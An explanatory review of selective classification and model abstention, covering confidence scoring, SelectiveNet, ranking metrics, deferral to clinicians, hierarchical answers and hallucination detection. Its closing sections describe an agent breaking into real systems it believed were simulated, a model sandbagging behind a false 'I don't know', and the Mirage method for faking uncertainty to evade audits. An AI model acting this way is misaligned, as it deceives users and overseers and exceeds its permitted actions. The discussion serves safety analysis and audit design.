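Some of the poor rankings in the 523-network study can be fixed. In *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) looked for better confidence scores computed from a trained network's existing logits. With such a score, EfficientNet-V2-XL no longer ranked its predictions badly. After this fix, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed with abstention.

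This weakens the study's advice on architectures. EfficientNet-V2-XL already had the information needed to rank its predictions, but softmax response extracted it poorly. A developer could reasonably start with the most accurate network and then fix its confidence score. The finding doesn't weaken the case for ranking, since the whole improvement came from ranking the same predictions better.

Training recipes may cause part of the damage. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) attributes the damage to label smoothing, a common technique in which the training labels are slightly less than certain, such as 90% cat instead of 100%. Label smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because all three recipes behind the best vision transformers in the 523-network study used it.

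### Training a network to abstain

All these repairs start from a network that learned to answer everything. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argued that a network should instead learn what to answer and what to skip at the same time. They compare two students preparing for an exam that has ten questions, each on a different topic, and requires them to answer five. The student who studies only the five easiest topics should get a better grade than the one who studies all ten.

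SelectiveNet is a single network with three outputs, or heads, on a shared body:

- The prediction head gives the label.
- The selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether the network answers.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the label, but learns from every training example and has no role after training.

The developer chooses a target coverage c, and the first two heads learn by minimising

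$$\hat r(f,g)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;c-\hat\phi(g)\bigr)^2$$

where the first term is the average loss on the accepted training examples and the second is a penalty for accepting fewer than c, with λ set to 32. Without the penalty the network could drive its error to zero by accepting hardly anything. The auxiliary head's ordinary loss gets equal weight in the total. Its job is to keep the shared body learning from all the examples, since otherwise the network would settle on an easy subset before it had learned useful features.

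Geifman and El-Yaniv reported lower error than softmax response on three image tasks:

| Task | Coverage | Softmax response error | SelectiveNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |
| House numbers | 95% | 1.39% | 1.40% |
| House numbers | 80% | 0.61% | 0.53% |
| Cats and dogs | 80% | 0.68% | 0.35% |

The method also works for predicting quantities, where there is no softmax output to use. When predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients, SelectiveNet had 7% to 17% lower error than Monte Carlo dropout at coverages of 80% and below. The paper's text gives 27% to 30%, but those are the error values themselves, copied from the wrong column.

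One of the SelectiveNet paper's own experiments casts doubt on the exam analogy. The researchers trained networks for five target coverages on CIFAR-10, then tested each at all five by moving the threshold. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79%, and the one trained for 80% had 0.86%. The difference is within the noise, so it isn't evidence against SelectiveNet, but it suggests that preparing for an exact coverage mattered little. The network trained for 90% was clearly worse only at 70% coverage, where its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%.

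Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, then asked which part of such networks produced the gains. They took a trained SelectiveNet, ignored its selection head, and ranked its predictions by softmax response instead, which lowered the error. They concluded that the gains came from the better classifier that the special training had produced, not from the learned selection mechanism. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) likewise reports that SelectiveNet and the paper's own variant, which uses softmax response as a guide during training, both do better when they use softmax response for the final selection.

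So the 2019 paper was right that training with abstention in mind can help, but apparently wrong about why. The result weakens the case for SelectiveNet and strengthens the case for the simpler 2017 method, which also needs less training because one network serves every coverage level. Ordinary confidence remains hard to beat. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report an ImageNet benchmark in which a single standard network was highly competitive with much more elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty, some of which did consistently worse.

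### Disputes over how to measure ranking

AUROC can rise when a model becomes less accurate, a weakness that Ding and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The ten predictions in the first section form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right one has the higher confidence in 17 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. If the ninth prediction, made with confidence 0.58, had been wrong instead of right, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, but the AUROC would rise to 0.92 because a low score would now belong to an error.

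Galil and colleagues reply that this experiment is artificial, because a real network that changed its prediction would rarely keep exactly the same confidence. They add that if one keeps making correct low-confidence answers wrong until the AUROC reaches 1, the result resembles Model B. They argue that Model B really is better at estimating uncertainty, because it perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

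The second reply is unconvincing for a model that may abstain. In the list of ten, spoiling three answers gives an AUROC of 1, and the resulting model can give four answers without error. The original model could already do that, and it made fewer errors at higher coverage. Spoiling answers doesn't improve selective risk at any threshold.

The evidence from real networks is stronger. Across the 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the network with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. In practice, inaccurate models don't seem to get higher AUROCs, though the metric is safer for comparing scores on one classifier than for choosing between classifiers.

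Ding and colleagues preferred the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. El-Yaniv had helped introduce it in 2018. The later paper argues against using it alone, because it mixes ranking with accuracy. Model A scores better than Model B on AURC, and EfficientNet-V2-XL scores better than the small vision transformer that did better under strict error limits. A corrected version subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would leave, but this only partly solves the problem. For two models that each give all their predictions the same confidence, one 80% accurate and the other 20%, the corrected areas are 0.178 and 0.318, although neither model ranks its predictions at all.

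Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC and the other existing summary measures failed requirements they considered basic. One problem is that AURC depends heavily on the few most confident predictions. Among ten predictions ranked by confidence, a mistake at the top adds 29 times as much to the average as a mistake at the bottom, because selective risk at low coverage divides the number of mistakes by very few answers. Their alternative, AUGRC, multiplies each selective risk by its coverage to give the share of all inputs that the model answers incorrectly, which lowers the ratio to ten.

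Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. Someone who will accept only the most confident 20% of predictions may want mistakes among them to count heavily. When the acceptable error rate is known, Galil and colleagues recommend measuring the coverage available at that rate. This is the most useful number for a hospital or a carmaker, and they can use it without agreeing on which area-under-the-curve metric is best.

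### When better ranking is not enough

A model can have a bad risk-coverage curve without ranking its predictions badly. Rabanser and Papernot measure the gap between a model's accuracy at each level of coverage and the accuracy it would have if it accepted all its correct predictions before any wrong one. The ten-prediction model is right seven times, so a perfect ranking would let it give seven answers without error. In its actual ranking, one of the first seven is wrong, so its accuracy at 70% coverage is 14 percentage points lower than it could be.

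They bound this shortfall by a sum of five terms: ranking error, label noise, a classifier too simple for the task, chance variation in a finite sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. In their experiments, noisy labels and weak classifiers both widened the shortfall considerably. The terms interact, so one can't always say how much each contributes. A larger network, for instance, may improve both the predictions and their ranking.

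If every one of Model A's predictions really has the same 5% chance of being wrong because the market is noisy, no score computed from the same inputs could rank them better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Improving the ranking would require better data about the companies.

But the 95% may be an average of, say, 99% for banks and 80% for mining firms. Model A would then be badly calibrated within each group despite being perfectly calibrated overall. Correcting its confidence group by group would give bank shares higher scores than mining shares, which would also improve the ranking. Calibration and ranking therefore conflict less than the investment example suggests, provided the model is calibrated within many groups and not only on average.

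Rabanser and Papernot describe testing whether a model's ranking can still improve by training a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. There is room for improvement if the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's confidence does. Otherwise, the developer may do better to work on cleaner labels or a more accurate classifier.

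## What abstention offers in high-stakes use and to AI safety

Even a model that ranks its predictions perfectly leaves someone else to deal with the inputs it rejects. El-Yaniv's selective risk measures only the answers the model gives. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe a related approach, learning to defer, which also counts the mistakes of the person who takes over. If that person is wrong on a share h of the rejected inputs, the error rate of model and person together is

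$$\phi R+(1-\phi)h$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of cases with a 1% error rate and abstains on the rest, where it would be wrong 30% of the time. If it answered everything, the overall error rate would be 6.8%. If doctors take the rejected cases instead, the overall rate falls to 4.8% when they are wrong on 20% of those cases, but rises to 8.4% when they are wrong on 38%. Most of the errors come from the rejected cases, which the model's 1% guarantee doesn't cover. Handing over a case helps only if the person is better than the model at that kind of case, and cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

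### Drivers and doctors as the fallback

A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the road covers about 140 metres before reacting. If the model abstains when an obstacle is 100 metres away, that is too late. A stricter threshold may give earlier warnings, but it also causes more needless handovers. The car could instead have a fallback that needs no driver, such as slowing down or pulling over, but this would have to work reliably in the same conditions that made the model abstain.

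Doctors usually have more time, but at 65% coverage a hospital with 1,000 scans a day would need them to read 350. They must also judge those cases as well as they would have without the model, and one experiment suggests that they may not.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on 45 real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half or so saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The results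 below cover only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the prediction to be withheld:

| | No AI | AI shows the prediction | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed almost all of the extra overtreatment that the wrong predictions had caused, but none of the extra undertreatment. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in undertreatment was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions for which the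 AI showed a prediction.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and a real confidence score would let some wrong predictions through. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest. Training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

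Instead of leaving a blank, a system can give the expert the rejected prediction as a low-confidence candidate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* suggests for identifying molecules. This has its own risk, since clinicians in the experiment did worst when they saw the wrong predictions. But those predictions were not marked as doubtful, and a clear warning might change the result.

A large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening had better results than standard screening, but it tested triage rather than abstention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, with screening where an AI risk score determined whether one or two did. Among about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard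 screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading workload. The trial is good evidence for using a model's score to direct doctors' attention, but because a radiologist still read every scan, it doesn't show how doctors act when a model declines to answer.

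### A less specific answer instead of none

A model with low confidence in every specific answer may still have high confidence in a broader, useful one. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies brain tumours from MRI scans and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant subtypes. An ordinary selective classifier with any threshold above 0.33 would abstain, even though the three probabilities add up to a 0.99 probability that the tumour is malignant. A hierarchical selective classifier could instead answer "malignant".

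The method needs a tree that groups specific classes into broader ones. The score of a broad class is the sum of the scores of the specific classes under it. The model then follows what they call the climbing rule:

1. Start with the specific class that has the highest score.
2. If its score reaches the threshold, give that class as the answer.
3. Otherwise move up to the next broader class and check again.

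The root of the tree contains every class, so answering with the root is the same as abstaining. Adding scores makes sense only if they behave like probabilities, so Goren and colleagues apply temperature scaling first. Calibration therefore matters more in this method than in all-or-nothing abstention.

Coverage now has to measure how specific an answer is. For a class v that contains n(v) of the N specific classes, it is

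$$\phi(v)=1-\frac{\log n(v)}{\log N}$$

Among 1,000 classes, an answer that narrows the possibilities to ten has a coverage of two-thirds. The formula does not take into account what the answer is for. If five of ten tumour types are malignant, the answer "malignant" has a coverage of only 0.30, though this may be what the doctor most urgently needs to know.

The algorithm chooses a threshold that, with high probability, keeps accuracy on new inputs close to a target. Any class that contains a correct class is also correct, so a stricter threshold never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Each labelled calibration example therefore has a lowest threshold at which the model gets it right. For n examples and a target accuracy of 1 − α, the algorithm sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration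 sample, accuracy on new inputs is within a margin ε of the target. With 5,000 examples, a 95% target and δ = 0.1, the margin is about half a percentage point.

This guarantee is weaker than SGR's. Its margin allows deviation in either direction, so accuracy may fall slightly below the target. Answers at the root also count as correct, so if a fifth of inputs end there, 95% accuracy overall means only about 94% on the rest.

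Goren and colleagues tested the climbing rule on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. It reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 15% on average compared with all-or-nothing abstention. Because this figure averages over the whole curve, the reduction in errors at a particular threshold may differ. On six classifiers of plant and animal species, the reduction in area was 24%. With a 99% target, the threshold algorithm achieved average coverage of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method.

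ImageNet and biological species come with ready-made trees. A language model can generate a tree where none exists, but the tree has to suit the decision. If the tumour tree groups types by the tissue they grow from, three malignant candidates may be on different branches, and the classifier may have to climb to the root before it is confident enough. Someone who knows how doctors will use the answer should therefore check the tree.

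### Language models

A language model has no fixed list of labels, and one reply can contain dozens of claims. If a reply makes 20 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the reply is free of errors only 67% of the time. Rejecting the whole reply because of one doubtful claim would discard the other 19. The model could instead leave that claim out or make it vaguer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. Moving from the first answer to the second is much like climbing a class tree.

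To decide when to abstain, the system needs a confidence score. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025), which lists El-Yaniv among its eight authors, presents such a score for detecting hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. The method starts from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Simpler methods use only the probability of the token the model chose. If that probability is 0.5, they can't distinguish a case where one other token has the remaining 0.5 from a case where fifty others have 0.01 each.

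Their detector, LOS-Net, is a small neural network. For every token in a reply, it receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in order, plus the probability and rank of the chosen token. It learns from replies labelled right or wrong. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best simple score for each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B: simple score | Mistral 7B: LOS-Net | Llama 3 8B: simple score | Llama 3 8B: LOS-Net |
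|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (HotpotQA) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Roles in films | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The best results by far are for sentiment, an ordinary classification task with a fixed set of labels. On the general knowledge questions, the score still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about 27% of pairs. LOS-Net did no better than the simple scores when it was used on a new task or language model without retraining. It usually beat them after less than a minute of further training on the new data, so users need some labelled replies from their own setting. The paper evaluates the score by how well it ranks replies, and doesn't turn it into a rule for abstaining with a guaranteed error rate.

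Later work has improved on LOS-Net in at least one setting. The detector in *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the probabilities as a time series and needs only the top 20 for each token, about as many as commercial providers usually reveal. Its F1 score, which counts both missed hallucinations and false alarms, averaged 0.63 across ten types of task, against 0.54 for a version of LOS-Net limited to the same 20. HALT's overall AUROC was still only 0.72. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached an AUROC of 0.95 with a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, but they tested it on prepared pairs of true and hallucinated text, which may be easier than judging what a model has just written.

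A good score is of little use if developers train the model to guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

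$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if } p>t$$

This is Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 1 − t. A wrong answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 points at t = 0.75, though the paper lists the second penalty as 2.

The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not that the tests cause models to guess. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support for the causal claim. They tested successive versions of one model during its training, and it became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

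Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Size made almost no difference among the 20 models tested. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their original models. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

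The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures may not hold for models from late 2026. Another language model was used to classify which replies counted as abstentions, and its classifications matched those of human judges 88% of the time. A system prompt listing situations that call for abstention improved the results without causing many needless refusals, so part of the problem may be easy to fix.

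Unanswerable questions also differ from the problem El-Yaniv studied, in which classifiers abstain when they may miss a right answer that exists. The question about the dog has no right answer until someone supplies the weight, so the model should ask for it. If it invents a weight instead, it may do the arithmetic with high confidence, and a threshold on that confidence would not catch the mistake.

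### Wrong goals and long tasks

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, presents abstention as a way to make machine learning safer in high-stakes use. The claim is reasonable for mistakes that a confidence score can reveal. It doesn't extend to a system that pursues the wrong goal, because such a system can be confident and correct about how to achieve it. A stricter confidence threshold would leave only the actions most likely to achieve that goal. El-Yaniv's papers on selective classification address prediction errors and don't offer abstention as a remedy for misaligned goals.

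Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills and tells the agent that the targets are simulations, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The agent breaks into real systems despite signs that they are real. A score estimating whether each command will work would not stop it, because the commands do work. An agent that stopped to ask whenever it was unclear whether a target was real might prevent the harm. But it would have to estimate its uncertainty about that specific question and act on it, and an agent trained only to finish its task may do neither.

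Concealed underperformance is an even harder problem. A model might be able to do a task well but deliberately do it badly because the task conflicts with a goal it acquired in training. An open refusal would be better, since the user could then look for help elsewhere. But such a model could also falsely answer "I don't know", and the user could not tell from a low confidence score whether it was unable or unwilling to do the task.

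Even an agent with good goals can cause harm on long tasks, because small risks accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about 0.01% per step, which only a very large set of labelled examples could guarantee. The examples would also have to resemble the steps the agent will face, which is hard to ensure because each action changes what the agent sees next. Frequent abstention also disrupts long tasks. An agent that stops for help on 5% of steps has less than a 1% chance of completing 100 steps without a pause, and stopping halfway through a payment or a software update may itself do harm.

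### When the operator fakes uncertainty

The organisation that runs a model may also have reasons to make it abstain. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model uncertain about these applicants, then sends them through a slow, demanding review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals, and the lender can call the delay a safety measure.

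The researchers show how to do this with a training method called Mirage. The model trains as usual except on the targeted group, where it learns to give every label nearly the same probability, with a small advantage for the right one. With two labels, that could mean 0.55 for "will repay" and 0.45 for "will default". The predictions remain accurate, so an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects the whole group.

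Calibration is the main defence here, though it matters less than ranking for ordinary abstention. If the model is right about 95% of the applicants to whom it assigns a confidence of 0.55, that confidence is far too low. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check for such gaps on a reference dataset. The lender would supply a cryptographic proof that the scores came from the model it actually uses, without revealing the model.

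The reference data must include the people the lender wants to avoid. Even then, a gap of 0.40 for a group that makes up 2% of the data adds at most 0.008 to the average calibration error, so the auditor should examine each confidence level and, where possible, each group. The audit also doesn't cover what happens after the model abstains. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still make the review so slow that applicants give up, and a regulator would have to measure waiting times and final decisions to detect this.
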